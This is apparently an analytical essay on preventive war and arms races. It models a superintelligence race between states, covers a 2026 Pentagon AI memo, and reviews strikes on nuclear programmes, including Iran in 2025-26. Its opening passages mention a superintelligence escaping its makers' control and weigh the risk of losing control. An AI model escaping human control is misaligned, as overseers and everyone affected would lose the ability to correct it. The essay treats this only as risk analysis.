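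A state that expected to be powerless against a rival once the rival's project was complete would have a strong reason to attack the project before then. Katzke and Futerman think the leading state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they might win the race. Rivals that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, and a project that needs huge data centres would be hard to hide. Rivals that thought they might win would have to be close behind, which would leave no time for safety work. Spies might also steal enough to let the rivals keep up, in which case the leader would gain very little from racing.

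The danger of losing control also grows under these assumptions. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. To surpass every other country's AI, it would probably have to improve very fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. If the makers did keep control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power inside their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American project that succeeded in this way might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

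They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They argue that even far from perfect inspections could therefore be good enough. They also expect inspections to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because the largest training projects would stand out from ordinary commercial work. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power.

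This argument depends mostly on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman assign a payoff of only 2 to a state that races alone and wins, because they think it would probably face war, lose control of the system or lose its freedom. A government that was more optimistic about any of these risks might put the figure above 10, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Another of their examples shows how much the estimates matter. Suppose that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one. If it does not, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China kept control. On these estimates, the United States should build the system, even at a 10 per cent risk to human survival. But this leaves out the danger of provoking a war. If building the system also carried an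 independent 15 per cent chance of a war just as bad, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent, and the United States would do better to wait.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before a moratorium served each state's interests. Each of two states can race, with a 15 per cent risk that its system escapes control if it wins, or pause until it can build the system safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs each state C. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

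C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e<sup>−0.15/σ</sup>) × (1 − P) − 1.

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both sides follow the same policy, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is for a given lead in capability.

If two evenly matched states are in a fairly predictable contest (σ = 0.1) and the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The states race if a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. From 1.6 to about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and pausing together is stable. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced. The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the contest is less predictable (σ = 0.2), because racing then gives less of an advantage. They also fall if the winner's prize is smaller.

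A state that is far behind has more reason to gamble. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 95 per cent of the time. By racing while the leader pauses, the weaker state can raise its chance of winning from about 5 per cent to 19 per cent. In the predictable contest, it will race unless a disaster would be nearly four times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader has so little to gain from racing that it would pause in any case.

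These results depend on the model's generous assumption that a state can pause and then build superintelligence without any risk. If some risk remained after years of work, a disaster would have to be worse to justify the delay.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people's estimates of C are rising. They point to warnings from leading researchers, polls in which most Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it is safe, and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This is decent evidence that the worry has spread, but weaker evidence about what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to succeed.

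### Whether the rival would stop

Tan agrees with Katzke and Futerman that losing the race could be ruinous and that an accident would harm everyone. They disagree about what the rival would do if the state held back. Tan studies a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan says this differs from the model of Abraham and colleagues, where each country can still choose the slower pace. Katzke and Futerman think the rival would also rather stop, and will do so if it trusts the other side.

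A worse accident makes a state more willing to wait. In the first illustration, where an accident left both states with 0, deploying early was the better choice once the chance q of the rival going first passed 0.26. If an accident instead left each state with −1, the threshold would be about 0.42. It would be 0.68 at −5 and 0.88 at −20. The severity of the accident stops mattering only when q is 1, because a state that is certain its rival will deploy during the year cannot reduce the danger by waiting and may as well try to win.

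The cancellation effect holds for a state that is certain it cannot stop its rival, but few governments could be that certain. Tan takes the acceleration of AI work in the United States and China in 2024 and 2025, despite experts' warnings, as a sign that the two countries are already in the suicide region. They may be, but governments would behave the same way if they thought the risk was small.

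This other explanation is also a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, because two rational governments can disagree about the risk. Suppose one puts the chance of a disaster at 30 per cent and the other puts it at 1 per cent. The second has almost nothing to gain from another year of safety work and will probably deploy now. The first may realise this and decide to deploy too. To stop the race, the cautious government would have to convince its rival that it can be trusted to wait, and also that the technology is dangerous.

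### Whether speed shortens the danger

In all these models, haste adds danger, which a state accepts in order to win. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree over whether a faster race would be more dangerous.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises with little understanding of each other's limits. Progress in AI may be even harder to judge, since it lies in code and private data centres rather than in missiles that others can count. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake. She also expects AGI to help leaders in a crisis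 by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

Kreps argues for moving fast while staying fairly open. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of computing facilities, but concedes that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may be at a disadvantage. A country that thinks it is winning has little reason to reveal how it is doing so, and a rival that can follow its progress also knows when to attack.

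Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the pace itself is the danger, because nobody yet knows how to understand or control AI systems reliably and competition leaves less time to learn. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that this change was partly due to better testing procedures. He also thinks the companies are far from being able to prevent theft by a capable state, so a country that rushes ahead may be giving its rivals the same technology.

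The two also expected very different timelines. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If the uncertain period will be short anyway, shortening it further gains less, and there is more reason to worry about what developers skip to do so.

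Kreps's and Brundage's concerns are easier to reconcile if the speed of safety work is treated separately from the speed of deployment. In the first illustration, with q at 0.1, a 30 per cent chance of attack during the year made the state deploy at once. If it could do the same safety work in six months, the chance of attack would fall to about 16 per cent, and it would do better to finish the work first. The state would spend less time exposed, as Kreps wants, without taking the risks that worry Brundage. Racing does not usually speed up safety work, because a state in a hurry tends to move people and computing power from safety to performance.

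### The Pentagon's case for speed

In January 2026 the American military adopted the argument for speed as policy. The Pentagon issued three coordinated memos on 9 January, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on them three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. In its AI strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" in which "speed wins." It tells commanders that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment." The memo does not define alignment, which could mean that AI systems reliably do what people intend or that the department's offices agree with one another.

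The department wants the newest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a main criterion when it buys them. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Officials are to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war." Project leaders must report monthly on how quickly they are deploying AI. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, with a first demonstration due within six months.

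The department could be assuming that rivals are likely to get ahead, that second place is worth very little, or that more testing would not make the systems much safer. The memo estimates none of these. It does say that the United States already leads its adversaries in the military use of AI, which ought to make waiting less risky.

A better argument for speed is that people learn by using a technology. The illustration leaves this out, since it assumes that a year of waiting makes the technology safer and a year of use teaches nothing. With ordinary software, people often learn more from use than from testing, and they can fix most failures. The memo makes this argument when it calls for rapid trials in which "failure accelerates learning." That is sensible for a program that handles supplies or summarises reports, but harder to defend for agents that help to choose targets, where a failure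 could kill people or start a fight with another nuclear power. The 30-day goal applies to the latest models regardless of their capabilities, so it would also cover a model whose first serious failure could not be repaired.

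## How often states have attacked rivals' weapons programmes, and what followed

If expected shifts in power lead to attacks, the spread of nuclear weapons should have caused many, because few things strengthen a country as suddenly as its first bomb. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state attacked nuclear sites in a country that had no nuclear weapons. All but a handful of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. For example, British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied Germany's atomic research, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft hit Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. Governments have more often planned an attack and then decided against it.

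### Attacks that leaders decided against

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic" they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it could threaten them. Malin (2009), in *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*, quotes him as an early example of a doctrine that many governments have since adopted in some form. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme, either before the first Soviet test in 1949 or in the years just after, when the Soviet arsenal was still small.

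The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that preventive war against the Soviet Union had serious support in Washington until about 1954. Officials expected the American lead to disappear once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy American cities, so they had the motive that Fearon and Powell describe. They were much less sure that they could win. NSC 68, a 1950 review of American strategy, estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That September the air force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. By early 1955 Eisenhower's official policy ruled out preventive war.

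China was much weaker, and President Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his government considered options including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the episode from declassified records, write that his government approached Moscow about acting together in July 1963, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study the next spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. An attack might also miss some of the plants, and would delay the bomb by a few years at best. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one a month later.

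The reasoning in the Chinese case fits Powell's condition well, since a small shift in power does not justify a very destructive war. But officials who already dislike the idea of war have a reason to call the danger small, and Kennedy had considered the same programme very dangerous. In the models, both sides know the size of the shift, whereas in Washington opinions about it differed and the prevailing view changed with the president.

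Some governments considered attacks but did not carry them out. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites at the time. The Soviet Union asked for American help in striking a South African plant in the 1970s but did not get it. In 1969, during a border conflict, it considered bombing China's nuclear facilities, although China had already tested a bomb.

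In 1994 American officials planned for a strike on North Korea. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that they "were prepared to risk a war" to stop its nuclear programme. The losses they expected from that war held them back, and North Korea agreed to a deal in which it would get reactors for electricity and remain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. That was twelve years after the planned strike, which is longer than most estimates of the delay gained by attacking a nuclear programme, although those who think the United States should have attacked can cite the test in support.

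### Two strikes on reactors

Israel has twice bombed another country's nuclear reactor. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the attack Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped to build at al-Kibar in Syria, before it began operating.

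Both targets were unusually easy. Each country depended on one main facility and neither was close to a bomb, so Israel could expect a single raid to gain it time. Neither was in a good position to hit back hard. Iraq was already fighting Iran, whose aircraft had slightly damaged Osiraq the year before. Israel had also fought wars with both countries. Some people suspected Algeria of wanting a bomb too, but Israel left its reactors alone, and Fuhrmann thinks it did so partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

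Before the Syrian raid, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to carry it out. Bush thought the bombing would be simple but expected "severe blowback" if he attacked a sovereign country without warning. Israel went ahead alone, and very few leaders objected. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about it. It did not retaliate, though it might have found it harder not to if it had announced what it was building.

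The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting the Iraqi reactor, and the agency's head called the raid an attack on the inspection system. Safeguards had not reassured Israel, which was worried about what Saddam would do with the reactor later. Inspectors could report only how Iraq was using it at the time.

### Whether the 1981 strike slowed Iraq

Supporters of preventive strikes mention Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor more often than any other case, but scholars still disagree about whether it helped. Its defenders argue that Iraq never got plutonium from the reactor and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the man who commanded Israel's air force at the time of the raid for making Cheney's job easier.

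The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the raid had much to delay. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. He also argues that the raid gave Saddam a stronger reason to want a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 study, which drew on Iraqi sources, found that the strike led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade after the strike, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

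Malin quotes Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, who said in 2006 that before the raid "we were only dabbling" and that money poured into the programme afterwards. Khadduri was remembering events from 25 years earlier, and he had reasons to play down what Iraq had been doing before 1981. Still, no one seriously disputes that the programme grew in the 1980s. It is harder to say how much it would have grown without the raid, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran.

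An invented example shows how a strike can make a weapons programme less likely to succeed but the government more likely to pursue it. Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of committing itself fully to building a bomb and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance of a bomb is then 24 per cent. A strike halves the chance of success to 40 per cent, but also makes the government angrier and more afraid. If the chance of full commitment rises to 50 per cent, the chance of a bomb falls to 20 per cent and the strike has worked. If it rises to 80 per cent, the chance of a bomb rises to 32 per cent. In this example, the strike backfires once the chance of full commitment passes 60 per cent. A strike gains least against a government that has not yet decided whether to commit itself, as seems to have been the case with Iraq in 1981.

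Kreps and Fuhrmann found evidence in *Attacking the Atom* that past strikes delayed the programmes they hit. But ending a programme is harder than destroying individual targets. Malin lists nine attacks or campaigns between 1942 and 2007 and reports that the attackers destroyed their targets in six, but finds that poor intelligence often led attackers to miss other important sites. In 1991 American bombers missed many of the Iraqi plants they aimed at and did not attack others because American officials did not know about them. International inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after the war, but Iraq gave them access only because it had lost.

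A defence of preventive action published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, proposes judging a strike by whether the target then decides to halt the dangerous parts of its programme. By this test the strike on Syria succeeded and the one on Iraq failed.

### Iran in June 2025

Iran was a much harder target. More than a decade before anyone attacked, Fuhrmann listed six sites there that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and warned that Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

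Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with attacks on the main enrichment sites. The Israeli operation was preventive, since Iran had no nuclear weapon to use, although Israeli ministers called it preemptive. President Trump said the American aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year and perhaps within months, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, and that its Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

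The two assessments do not contradict each other. Iran was hedging, in Narang's sense. It had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons need, but had not decided to build a bomb. Inspectors were visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants, so this was not the hidden investment in Debs and Monteiro's game. The uncertainty was about whether Iranian leaders would decide to build a bomb, a decision they could have carried out quickly, and Iran was attacked while it was still hedging.

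The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA about that plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years. That estimated delay is shorter than the one American officials had thought too small to justify attacking China.

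The uranium is a bigger problem than the buildings. By the IAEA's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that they have not been able to since the June 2025 attack. Iran suspended their access to the bombed sites, and by November 2026 they had inspected only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel far below weapons grade.

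### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials and hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone sites, and airfields. Those targets suggest aims well beyond the nuclear programme, though Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that nuclear facilities were hit in this war too. Iran responded by shutting the Strait of Hormuz.

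In June the two sides agreed on a memorandum to end the war. American officials who read the draft to journalists said that Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). This resembles the bargains over power itself that Chadefaux describes. The terms were lopsided in that a president can cancel a waiver in a day, but Iran, with its enrichment plants in ruins, would need much longer to re-enrich uranium it had diluted.

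Two months later, Julia Curlee and Ariane Tabatabai wrote in *Fighting While Talking* (2026) that the war had entered its "bargaining phase", with force and diplomacy going on together. By November Iran had ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad (International Business Times, *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country*, 2026), and the American government was negotiating quietly while considering more strikes. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal. The Arms Control Association, in *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), takes this as a sign that he had lost interest in an agreement, but thinks a new escalation unlikely because both American parties would oppose it.

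The day after Trump's statement, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where it thinks Iran keeps the enriched uranium. The vehicles could be moving the uranium to the undamaged plant, if that plant exists and works, or doing something harmless. Without inspectors, nobody outside Iran can tell. The agency and Western governments are like the rival in Bas and Coe's model who has gone many rounds without news, except that here the lack of news is a result of the earlier attack.

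Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. The complaint is convenient for Iran, which has a motive to hide the uranium whatever its plans are. But Iran also faces a real difficulty, as Saddam did before 2003, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is would help an attacker choose targets, and the United States cannot make a binding promise not to use it that way. An American promise to leave a disarmed country alone is as hard to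 believe as a promise of restraint from a state that is building a new weapon.

Iran's intentions are harder to judge than they were in early 2025. Iran says that its programme is peaceful and that it will return to full inspections once conditions allow. The attack killed the leader who, according to American intelligence agencies, had kept the weapons programme suspended for more than twenty years. His successors have seen Iran bombed twice while it had no nuclear weapon, and could reasonably conclude that stopping short of one was a mistake. They could also conclude that any attempt to finish one would bring a third attack. Public evidence does not show which view has prevailed.

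Vice President JD Vance blamed the Iran war for the Republican defeat in the November 2026 elections. The military lawyer Schmitt (2026) argues in *The Iran War* that the United States has won nearly every engagement and is still losing the war. Trump admitted that the war had raised prices but said that he would do it again, "because long term, it's the only answer". If the uranium survived, as the IAEA believes, the strikes have so far delayed Iran's programme but not ended it.

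### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either if they had previously fought the country building the facilities, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two countries had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for earlier violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers got the same figures when they reran the data. Plausible values run from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because there were so few attacks to study.

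These results suggest that a shift in power is not enough to cause a preventive attack. Britain became much stronger when it tested its first bomb in 1952, but nobody in Washington thought of attacking it. This is compatible with Powell's model, which assumes two states that already have something to fight over. But a theory of preventive attack has to explain hostility as well as power, and the spiral and deterrence models are two attempts to explain hostility.

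Fuhrmann and Kreps found no evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters states from attacking. Yet American officials worried about retaliation in 1994, and both Indira Gandhi's government and, in 2007, Bush worried about condemnation. The discrepancy may arise partly because the data include serious plans as well as actual strikes. A leader who prepares an attack but calls it off for fear of the consequences is therefore counted as willing to attack.

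Another difficulty in testing the theory on wars in general is that leaders act on how strong they expect a rival to become, while standard data sets record only how strong it was. Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore statistically forecasts each state's future power and uses the forecast to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war. When that chance went up, another state became more likely to start a war against it. This is the most direct statistical support for the theory, although the forecasts may differ a lot from what leaders believed.

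There is much less evidence of preemptive war. In a 1995 article, Reiter found only three preemptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's war of June 1967. Historians dispute at least the first case, in which German leaders also had a preventive motive.

### Programmes that nobody had to attack

Counting attacks can understate how much the threat of attack matters. If the threat deters a government from starting a programme, as in Debs and Monteiro's argument, there is no attack to count.

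The number of attacks on weapons programmes does not show how much the threat of attack influences governments. Suppose that a hundred governments would like a nuclear weapon, but seventy give up the idea because they expect an attack. The other thirty start programmes, and their rivals attack three of them. The threat decided what most of the hundred governments did, but a historian would find only thirty programmes and three attacks. The historian would find the same figures if the seventy had never wanted a nuclear weapon and the threat had hardly mattered.

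Bargains could similarly make the link between rising power and war look weaker than it is. If states negotiate most carefully over the most dangerous shifts in power, as Chadefaux thinks, the shifts that remain in the data are the ones that worried people least. Bell and Johnson's finding may therefore be an underestimate.

The record of successes is also biased, because attackers choose their targets. Israel struck Iraq and Syria when one raid could destroy the main facility, so we can infer little from those raids about how a strike would have gone in China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994. Fuhrmann made this point about Iran in particular, and events of the past eighteen months have largely supported his view.

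Only evidence about what governments were thinking can show whether a threat prevented a weapons programme or nobody wanted one. Iran may be a case in which a threat worked. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, the year American forces invaded neighbouring Iraq, and they attributed the halt mainly to international pressure. Fear of invasion may have been part of that pressure. If so, the threat worked for two decades, for as long as Iran could believe that stopping would keep it safe.

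### Shifting power in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by deciding who faces a shift in power. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had 470 students in Nanjing play a two-stage version of Fearon and Powell's game for small sums of money. In each stage, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens. The declining player can accept, or fight for all 20 tokens, in which case each side loses 5. Fighting cancels any offer already made. The declining player's probability of winning a fight falls from 0.8 in the first stage to 0.3 in the second.

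Fighting in the first stage is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, while fighting in the second is worth only 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1. A declining player who has accepted a good first offer has no reason to fight later, so a selfish rising player will offer nothing more. The declining player can expect at most the first stage's 10 tokens from peace, which is less than 11, so the theory predicts an attack every time. If the probability of winning in the first stage is 0.7 instead, attacking is worth only 9 tokens and the theory predicts no attacks.

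| Version of the game | Value of attacking at once | Prediction | Share who attacked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 11 | Attack | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | Attack | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 11 | Attack | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
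| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | Attack | 71.8% |

The students' choices moved in the direction the theory predicts when the experimenters changed the shift in power, the cost of fighting or the ability to commit, but the students did not come close to always attacking or never attacking. In the basic game, more than four in ten kept the peace when they could expect slightly more from war, perhaps because they preferred 10 certain tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. Many attacked even where the theory predicted peace, often because the first offer was too low.

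The commitment problem was clear. Declining players ignored what rising players said they would offer in the second stage, and they were right to, because in the basic game rising players who reached that stage offered about half a token on average. Making the announcements binding reduced attacks by only 12 percentage points. In 42 per cent of cases, rising players still promised less than the 11 tokens that an attack was worth, and most of those offers led to war. When they promised 11 or more, the attack rate fell to 32 per cent.

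Talking reduced attacks more than binding offers did, although nothing the players said was enforceable. Many pairs seem to have agreed in the chat on an equal division, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 in the first. The theory does not explain this, since a selfish player would agree to the equal division and then break the agreement. Students may be more honest than governments, or may find it harder to cheat somebody they have just talked to.

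Raising the cost of fighting nearly eliminated attacks in the later rounds, once rising players had learned to offer everything in the first stage. Only 7.8 per cent of declining players attacked after receiving that offer. This is the most encouraging result for states with nuclear weapons, because war would be very destructive for them, but it depends on both sides knowing how destructive and on the rising side being willing to concede that much.

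An earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley, published in 2011, tested the part of the theory about patience. Abbink and colleagues report that players in Tingley's game, which could go on indefinitely, attacked more often when future rounds counted for more. Fearon and Powell had predicted this, contrary to the common idea that people who care about the future are more peaceful.

These games leave out most of what makes real decisions hard. A student playing one decides alone, knows the exact odds, and stands to lose a few yuan, whereas Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers were arguing about the odds themselves.

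## What past weapons races show about fear and early deployment

Governments have responded to a rival's new weapon far more often by building their own than by attacking. The resulting races can be used to test whether arms races are spirals, in which each side arms mainly because it fears the other, and whether fear of a rival leads governments to deploy weapons early.

Lewis Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, gave the idea of a spiral its best-known mathematical form. Arlt (2018), in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, describes his model, which consists of two equations:

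dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' stocks of weapons, k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's stock, a and b measure how much the cost of its own stock restrains it, and g and h are standing grievances. Suppose a and b are 1 and both grievances are 10. If k and l are 0.5, each state stops at 20 weapons. If they are 0.9, each stops at 100, and if they are 1 or more, neither ever stops. The race therefore continues without limit only if the states' reactions to each other are at least as strong as the restraint from cost. Even if k and l are zero, so that neither state reacts to the other, each still builds 10 weapons.

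### The naval race before 1914

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under the navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, thought a smaller fleet than Britain's would be enough. According to the historian Holger Herwig, quoted by Weapons and Warfare, Tirpitz expected Britain to be the attacker in any war and to need a third more ships than the defender. A German fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's would then be too dangerous to fight, and Britain would have to take more account of German wishes overseas.

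Until the fleet reached that size, it would alarm Britain without being able to protect Germany. Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone," a clear case of a window of vulnerability. In 1807 Britain had attacked Copenhagen and seized the fleet of neutral Denmark to keep it out of French hands. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg 1966) describes the German belief that Britain would do the same to the German fleet. The belief had some basis. Admiral John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, who thought he was mad. Early in 1905 a junior Admiralty minister said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had read of the declaration of war in the newspapers. Two years later a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in the port of Kiel, and some parents kept their children home from school.

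Britain could see the German fleet growing and had years in which to attack it, but never did. It could stay ahead more easily by building ships. Seligmann explains in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that British yards had long built warships faster and in greater numbers than any other country's, so Britain could answer a rival's programme with a larger one that it would probably finish sooner.

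In October 1905 Britain laid down HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906. The ship had ten heavy guns where most battleships had four, and turbine engines, which no navy had yet tried in a battleship. It made every older battleship look out of date, including Britain's own, and Britain had many more of these than Germany. Britain built the ship partly out of fear of coming second, and not only to Germany. Japan and the United States were planning similar ships, and Admiral Fisher wanted Britain to have the first. Britain mainly risked its own lead, since every navy would start from almost nothing in the new type of ship.

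The Dreadnought also lengthened Germany's danger zone. Germany laid down its first ships of the new type in 1907 and had to widen the Kiel Canal to let them through, which took until June 1914. At the meeting in December 1912, Moltke wanted war "the sooner the better," while Tirpitz asked for another eighteen months. Both men were responding to expected shifts in power, but the army expected to fall behind Russia while the navy expected to gain on Britain.

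British fear peaked in 1909. In late 1908 the Admiralty learned that Germany had promised the contracts for two large ships several months ahead of schedule. It had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but now thought Germany would have 17 and might have 21, while Britain would have 18. A public campaign demanded eight new ships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." The government had ordered two the year before, and it eventually built all eight. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

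Seligmann shows that the reports were true and that the Admiralty believed them, although historians have often treated the scare as an invention to get money out of the Cabinet. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised the contracts early, and said he did so to get a better price. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Its officers had toured German shipyards and the Krupp gun works and seen how good they were, but they knew much less about the German navy's cumbersome procurement rules and its slow deliveries of armour plate. In 1906 the British naval attaché had reported that Germany could finish six battleships in two years if it gave priority to speed, but German yards were still taking 36 to 40 months in 1909.

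The spiral model explains this episode well, because each government had some evidence for its fears and interpreted it in the worst way. But the model does not explain why the race began, because the German laws of 1898 and 1900 were not a reply to any new British threat. Germany wanted a fleet that would give it leverage over Britain, which is closer to the deterrence model. The way the race ended is also closer to that model. Britain kept building, Germany began to put more of its money into the army, and in early 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. By one common count, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers when war broke out and Germany had 17. Four ships of that 12-ship lead were ones the scare had added to the number the Cabinet's economisers wanted.

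Yet Britain's naval lead did not deter Germany from risking war with it in July 1914, and the deterrence model does not explain the panic in Kiel. Germany looks most like the rival Glaser describes as both greedy and insecure. The naval race was slowing by the time war came, and the war began over the Balkans. The race probably mattered most by pushing Britain closer to France and Russia, which made German generals more afraid of encirclement.

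### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, and scientists who had fled Hitler were among the first to see what Germany might do with the discovery. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. In 1942, as the American effort was expanding to an industrial scale, German army officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists continued a small research programme but never got a reactor to work.

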